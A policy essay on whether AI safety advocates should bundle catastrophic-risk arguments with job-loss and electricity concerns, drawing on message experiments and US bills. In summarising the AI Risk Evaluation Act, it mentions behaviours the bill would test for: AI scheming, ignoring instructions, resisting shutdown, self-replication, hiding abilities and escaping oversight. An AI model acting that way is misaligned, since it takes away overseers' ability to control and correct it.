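Support for AI safety is also less politically divided than support for climate policy. Among people who saw the climate policies alone, liberals averaged 0.71 and conservatives 0.44. The AI Policy Institute found gaps of only two to six percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on the main safety measures in its survey. Climate advocates had few conservative supporters to lose, but a safety bill could lose many if it added a jobs program that Republicans see as a Democratic cause.

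The climate experiments tested packages of policies, not warnings. A combined bill has to include specific measures, but a legislator can mention layoffs in a speech about catastrophic risk without proposing any spending on workers, and may avoid some of the opposition that way.

### How to test a combined message

An experiment on bundling needs four groups: one that reads about jobs, one about catastrophe, one about both, and one about something unrelated. Marshall and colleagues had no group that rated the added policies alone, so they couldn't tell whether people disliked a combination or just one of its parts.

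In a hypothetical experiment, every participant can then send their representative a message supporting mandatory safety tests for advanced AI. The table shows the percentage who send it. Participants include equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

| | Neither | Jobs | Catastrophe | Both | Expected for both if the effects add up | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 20 | 26 | 24 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
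| Democrats | 22 | 32 | 26 | 42 | 36 | +6 |
| Republicans | 18 | 20 | 22 | 18 | 24 | −6 |

Among everyone, the jobs message adds 6 points to the 20 percent who act anyway, and the catastrophe message adds 4. If neither message affects how people respond to the other, the combined message should produce 20 + 6 + 4, or 30 percent. The last column compares this with the actual result:

difference = both − jobs − catastrophe + neither

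For everyone, that is 30 − 26 − 24 + 20, or zero. The combination is worth exactly the sum of its parts.

This average hides opposite reactions by party. The combined message does 6 points better than expected from its parts among Democrats and 6 points worse among Republicans, who are no more likely to act after reading it than if they had read neither message. A legislator in a safe Democratic seat should use the combined message, but one who needs Republican votes should talk about catastrophe alone.

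Comparing the combined message with the best single one is useful to an advocate who only cares about passing the bill, while comparing it with the expected sum helps a researcher learn whether the two arguments reinforce each other. If 28 percent of everyone had acted after reading both messages, the combination would have fallen 2 points short of the sum but still beaten the jobs message by 2 points. At 25 percent, it would have done better than the catastrophe message but worse than the jobs message.

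The texts should be about the same length, because a longer combined message may do better by giving people more to read, or worse by boring them. Half the people in the combined group should read about jobs first and the other half about catastrophe first. That would test the assumption behind the Engagious script, which always began with present harms. Some groups could also read about a real incident, either with or without the part on jobs.

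Such an experiment has to be large because its main result combines the sampling error of four groups. With 1,000 people in each group and about a quarter of them acting, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for a simple comparison of two groups. Reducing it to 3 points would require about 12,800 people in total, and splitting the results by party would require more.

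Researchers already use similar designs for related questions. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment registered in June, randomly combines one of three videos with other information. Its main outcomes concern jobs, income, redistribution and support for AI regulation.

Recording participants' home counties would let the researchers test whether local exposure matters. If the combined message worked better in places with high AI exposure than in otherwise similar places with low exposure, among people of the same party, that would suggest that local conditions affect when bundling works. The researchers should also contact participants again some weeks later, since the effects that Battiston and colleagues found on policy preferences had disappeared within a couple of months.

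Researchers could email the same four messages to 7,300 legislative offices, with about 1,825 offices in each group. If 5 percent of offices clicked a link, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 2 percentage points, so the experiment could detect only an effect that was large relative to the click rate. Emails offering the number of exposed workers in the legislator's own district might get more replies, and would also test whether legislators respond to local exposure once they know about it.

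## Bills that combine catastrophic risk with jobs and local costs

Two bills in the 119th Congress (2025–2027) address both catastrophic risk and labor concerns. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote a safety bill that mentions labor markets in passing. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York wrote one that would halt data center construction until Congress had dealt with unsafe AI, lost jobs, electricity bills and the wealth of technology companies. Neither bill appears to have left committee, so the evidence is descriptive, mostly bill texts, cosponsor lists and public statements. It can't show whether combining these issues helped or hurt either bill.

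### A safety bill that mentions labor markets

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for the most powerful AI models. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's SB 1047. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Those that released a model without cooperating would be fined at least $1 million a day. But a developer that cooperated could still release a model that did badly in the tests, because the bill leaves permanent rules to a later law.

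| Part of the bill | Catastrophic risk | Labor markets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening statement | Risks to national security and public safety as AI approaches human-level abilities | "Healthy labor and other markets" in a list of things at risk |
| Incidents to test for | Loss of control, scheming, use as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure | "Significant erosion" of healthy labor markets, in the same item as civil liberties and competition |
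| Recommendations to Congress | Self-replication, escape from human oversight, superintelligence | Threats to economic competition, "including in labor markets" |
| Duties of developers | Take part in testing and supply information | None specific to workers |

The bill describes loss of control in seven ways, from ignoring instructions to resisting shutdown. The department would also have to identify ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalization. The bill mentions labor markets three times, always as part of a list. It has no provisions for retraining workers, counting layoffs or extending benefits.

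The tests probably couldn't reveal much about jobs. An examiner can check whether a model hides its abilities, but the model's effect on a labor market depends on how many employers buy it and what they then do with their staff. The bill is close to a safety-only bill, so it provides only weak evidence about the effects of combining catastrophic risk with jobs and local costs.

### A pause with a long list of conditions

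The Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they don't threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the gains from AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth;
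- new data centers don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and do create union jobs;
- affected communities can approve or reject each project.

One of these laws would also have to end the pause explicitly. Under a literal reading, the pause could last indefinitely, since it's hard to see how any law could ensure that AI displaces nobody. But a later Congress could repeal the pause without meeting any of the conditions, so the conditions mainly show what the sponsors want in exchange for allowing data centers.

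The sponsors link job losses to catastrophic risk by quoting people who run technology companies. The bill opens with a list of ten warnings and predictions. Six are about machines replacing workers, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction about entry-level office jobs. Another is the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Five of the ten give a billionaire's net worth. The sponsors imply that a few very rich people are building something that they themselves expect to take people's jobs and perhaps their lives. But executives may exaggerate what their products can do, so their predictions are weak evidence of future job losses.

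The bill would also ban exports of AI chips for data centers and large-scale AI work to countries without comparable laws. The sponsors say this would stop a race to eliminate jobs or to build "an AI that destroys the planet" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

Their message changed a little over the year. The March announcement described the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". By June, the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) had replaced "the future of humanity" in the summary with "long-term economic and social stability". Only the summary changed, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) still contains the original phrase. Ocasio-Cortez also kept a line about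 "existential harm", so it is hard to tell whether the edit was strategic.

At a press conference on November 17, supporters talked mostly about local costs. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine on energy prices, the grid, pollution and health. Representative Jim McGovern of Massachusetts said "alarm bells are flashing" over AI but didn't name a particular danger. The environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted the event, which may explain the emphasis.

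### Cosponsors and progress

Blumenthal was the Hawley bill's only cosponsor at first. The bill had one Democratic cosponsor and no Republican ones in November 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, joined in March 2026. She chairs a subcommittee of the Commerce Committee, which has the bill. The committee might therefore consider it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. In June the committee had not acted and the bill had no other cosponsors, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

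An earlier post, Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), argues that the bill's compulsory disclosure, backed by fines, amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly grow into active regulation. The bill also gives the department no new money for the work. Hawley and Blumenthal would presumably accept part of the argument about regulation, since their bill asks for recommendations on licensing and oversight.

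The moratorium has more cosponsors but none from the Republican Party. Sanders introduced it on March 25 and had no Senate cosponsors in April. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine Democrats, and by August 31 she had 14, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, out of more than 200 House Democrats. The committees had not acted on the moratorium, and supporters were still asking for a vote in mid-November.

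Both bills will expire in early January unless Congress passes them first, but the moratorium may have a better chance in the next Congress because Democrats won both chambers in November. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most bills reach the House floor. But President Trump supports building more data centers and could veto the bill.

The next table compares the two bills with narrower ones, using the counts in Legisletter's *AI Regulation* from April 2026.

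| Bill | Main subject | Chamber | Cosponsors | Latest action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Catastrophic risk, with mentions of labor markets | Senate | 2 | September 2025 |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Catastrophic risk, jobs, wealth and local costs | Senate | 0 | March 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protecting AI workers who report dangers or lawbreaking | Senate | 6 | May 2025 |
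| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Disclosure of models' training data, capabilities and risks | House | 3 | March 2026 |
| AI and Critical Technology Workforce Framework Act | Skills for technology careers | Senate | 1 | April 2025 |
| Protecting Families from AI Data Center Energy Costs Act | Disclosure of effects on household bills | House | 15 | December 2025 |

The combined bills had neither unusually many nor unusually few cosponsors. Hawley's bill had fewer than the whistleblower bill, the nearest the Senate had to a safety-only bill, but more than the workforce bill, which dealt only with jobs. The moratorium bill was only a few weeks old at the time of these counts, and its House version later gained almost as many cosponsors as the energy-cost bill.

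The number of cosponsors is also a poor guide to whether a bill will advance. The DEFIANCE Act, which lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue, had eight cosponsors and passed the Senate in January 2026. The House version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act had 28 and hadn't advanced since its introduction in September 2025.

At least one jobs-only bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, got a subcommittee hearing, and neither combined bill is known to have gotten that far. But leaving jobs out of a safety bill doesn't guarantee agreement between the parties. In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the main safety-only bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which proposes federal oversight of the most advanced models. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* reports that their proposal won early support from some safety advocates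 and industry insiders. It also angered Democrats, because the June draft could have limited state AI laws.

Trahan still cited job losses to explain why she was working on AI safety, telling NOTUS that "automation and offshoring took our jobs a generation ago". A legislator can raise both concerns in a speech without including labor policy in the bill.

With so few bills, we can't tell how much difference bundling made. A Republican might refuse to sign on to the moratorium because of its wealth-sharing plans, because it stops construction, or because Sanders wrote it. A fair comparison would need the same safety rules with and without the jobs provisions. The best evidence would be a roll-call vote on an amendment to add those provisions to a safety bill or remove them from one.

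Hawley mostly addresses catastrophic risk, jobs and electricity costs in separate bills, which suggests another way to build a coalition. He partnered with Blumenthal on a bill on AI testing and on the GRID Act, which would make data centers supply their own power, and with Mark Warner on a bill on reporting AI layoffs. A Democrat can support one of these bills without accepting Hawley's views on the others. However, none of the three appears to have reached a floor vote, so separate bills have done no better than combined ones so far.

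### Unions and AI safety groups

The sponsors name no union or AI safety group as a supporter in either of their announcements of the moratorium. Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”* lists Demand Progress, People Power United, the National Campaign for Justice and the Democracy for America Advocacy Fund among the groups campaigning for it. These progressive organizations also work on many other issues.

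AI safety groups and unions sometimes want the same things. Legisletter groups both with lobbyists seeking "guardrails" on AI, but its examples suggest a loose grouping rather than a joint campaign. The Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, reported spending at most $30,000 in a quarter on filings that named any of the 32 bills Legisletter follows. The AI Integrators Council, an industry group, reported up to $680,000. These figures don't measure how much either group spent on the two combined bills.

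The building trades oppose the moratorium even though the Sanders bill promises them union jobs. In September 2026, unions representing electricians, plumbers, sheet metal workers, iron workers and insulators joined OpenAI, SoftBank, Blackstone and the data center operator QTS in the American Infrastructure Alliance. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reports that the alliance will campaign in seven states and hopes to prevent moratoriums by agreeing on standards for new projects. Kenneth Cooper, the president of the electricians' union, said that blanket bans would "threaten good middle-class jobs". The bill would require union labor only after the pause, so electricians may reasonably prefer projects that offer them work this year.

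The alliance also argues that people will accept data centers on the right terms. In its poll, 67 percent of Ohioans had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18 percent a favorable one, but the results flipped when the question included promises of low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. A group that wants to build data centers paid for the poll, and residents may doubt such promises outside a survey.

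Other unions worry more about what AI will do once the data centers open. The Teamsters want safety operators in driverless vehicles, and the AFL-CIO wants states to limit AI surveillance of workers. "There is no single voice for labor," the labor scholar Arthur Wheaton says in Bomey (2026), *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*. At its June convention the AFL-CIO acknowledged AI's threat to workers but said that "responsible data center growth" was possible with union labor.

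The organizer Stephen Lerner disagrees with the building trades. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he argues that unions grow when they join larger movements, and that data centers offer only a temporary boom. The share of construction workers in unions has fallen from about 80 percent at the end of the Second World War to 11 percent now, even though the industry has added almost 7 million jobs. In his view, more construction alone hasn't rebuilt the unions, so they should side with the residents who oppose data centers. However, his argument concerns the future of the labor movement and offers little to workers whose next contract is at a data center.

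Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that the building trades could demand safety measures, job protection and a share of profits in return for their work, because AI companies need construction workers and face growing public opposition. This compromise would combine the same concerns as the Sanders bill without stopping construction. A council of iron workers in California set a small precedent by supporting SB 1047.

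### Would a broader bill win more votes?

Supporters of a broad campaign think it can unite people who rarely vote together. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) argues that opposition to data centers can bring together red and blue communities, and rural and urban ones. Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoriums in March, so there was already a movement to recruit from. But someone who opposes a nearby data center may have no opinion on whether the government should approve new AI models.

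Local harms may also make AI seem more urgent. Caleb Knapp, a lobbyist at the Alliance for Secure AI, told NOTUS that many people expect AI to become "much more of a kitchen-table issue". Representative Zoe Lofgren said constituents were asking her colleagues more and more questions about it. But voters who bring up electricity bills may be satisfied with a law on electricity bills, and the message experiments can't show whether their concern would extend to catastrophic risk.

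Populists in both parties distrust technology companies, so a broad bill might attract some Republicans. After Republicans' heavy losses in November, Hawley called for a moratorium on data centers. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists possible partners, including Sanders, Blumenthal, Republican Roger Marshall of Kansas and Democrat Raphael Warnock of Georgia. Hawley scores 2 and Blumenthal just under 2 on Newsweek's five-point AI scorecard, which puts them much closer to each other than to many members of their own parties.

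But these senators don't all want the same pause. Marshall supports local moratoriums. Warnock wants a statewide one in Georgia, with exceptions for projects that don't raise people's bills, pollute or depend on secret deals. None of his conditions concerns dangerous AI models or sharing the companies' wealth. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek there is a difference between "a coalition demanding accountability and one prepared to halt construction nationally". He agrees with Hawley that households shouldn't pay for data centers, but considers a national moratorium blunt and expensive.

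Hasan's objection is a problem for anyone who wants AI safety rules but not a construction ban, because they would have to accept the whole Sanders package to get its model reviews. The sponsors answer that a pause would slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up". A pause would also give AI companies a strong reason to accept safety laws, unlike a bill that only asked for reviews. This leverage exists only if the pause can pass. When the bill was launched, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) described passage as unlikely in either chamber.

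Adding jobs provisions to an AI safety bill can also turn safety into a partisan dispute. Representative Greg Casar told NOTUS that Democrats could stand with "everyday people" and leave Republicans with "scumbags like David Sacks and Elon Musk". That may be an effective campaign message, but it won't help recruit Republican cosponsors. In the climate experiments, some additions to a package similarly drove away the side that disliked them. Supporters of bundling can reply that Hawley and other Republicans already sponsor bills on AI and jobs. However, those bills would mostly gather data or pay for training, whereas the Sanders bill would redistribute wealth.

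### From alarm to votes on electricity

Members of Congress have talked openly about catastrophic risk from AI without voting on it. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives and academics on April 16, 2026. Republican Eli Crane of Arizona asked whether the AI race meant "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Democrat Maxwell Frost of Florida feared disaster if Congress waited, and said, "I don't have faith in this institution".

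Others at the meeting raised more local or practical concerns. Republican Eric Burlison of Missouri compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Democrat Yassamin Ansari of Arizona brought up AI's energy use. Members also worried about deepfakes, government data and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told them he didn't think AI would kill everyone but wanted the government to seriously fund safety research.

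None of the eight members named in the article about the roundtable had cosponsored the House moratorium by the end of August. That is unsurprising for the Republicans. The Democrats may have wanted a narrower law, or found it easier to express alarm than to agree on a remedy.

In late September, with the Senate in session for one more week before the midterm elections, News From The States reported that Congress could plausibly act only on electricity costs, despite warnings of a threat to humanity. Senate Democrats then blocked the bill on electricity costs as too weak. The Senate voted at least eight times that autumn on bills about who pays for data centers' power, including later votes on the Affordability and Jobs Act, but never voted on either combined bill.

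The Affordability and Jobs Act may have crowded out the safety bills by letting senators claim to have acted on AI, but those bills were stuck in committee long before September. Electricity was already a major election issue, so the warnings about catastrophe may have had nothing to do with the votes on it. The timing of the renewed campaign for a moratorium is also evidence against crowding out. Hawley called for a pause, and McGovern and Pingree held their press conference, while the Senate was still voting on the Act, so action on costs evidently didn't satisfy them.

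The new law may satisfy some of the voters whom the Sanders bill's supporters need. It partly meets one of the bill's conditions, that data centers should not raise other people's electricity bills. If electricity bills stop rising, people who wanted a pause only for that reason could stop supporting it, and the remaining supporters will have to argue for reviewing AI models and protecting jobs without them.
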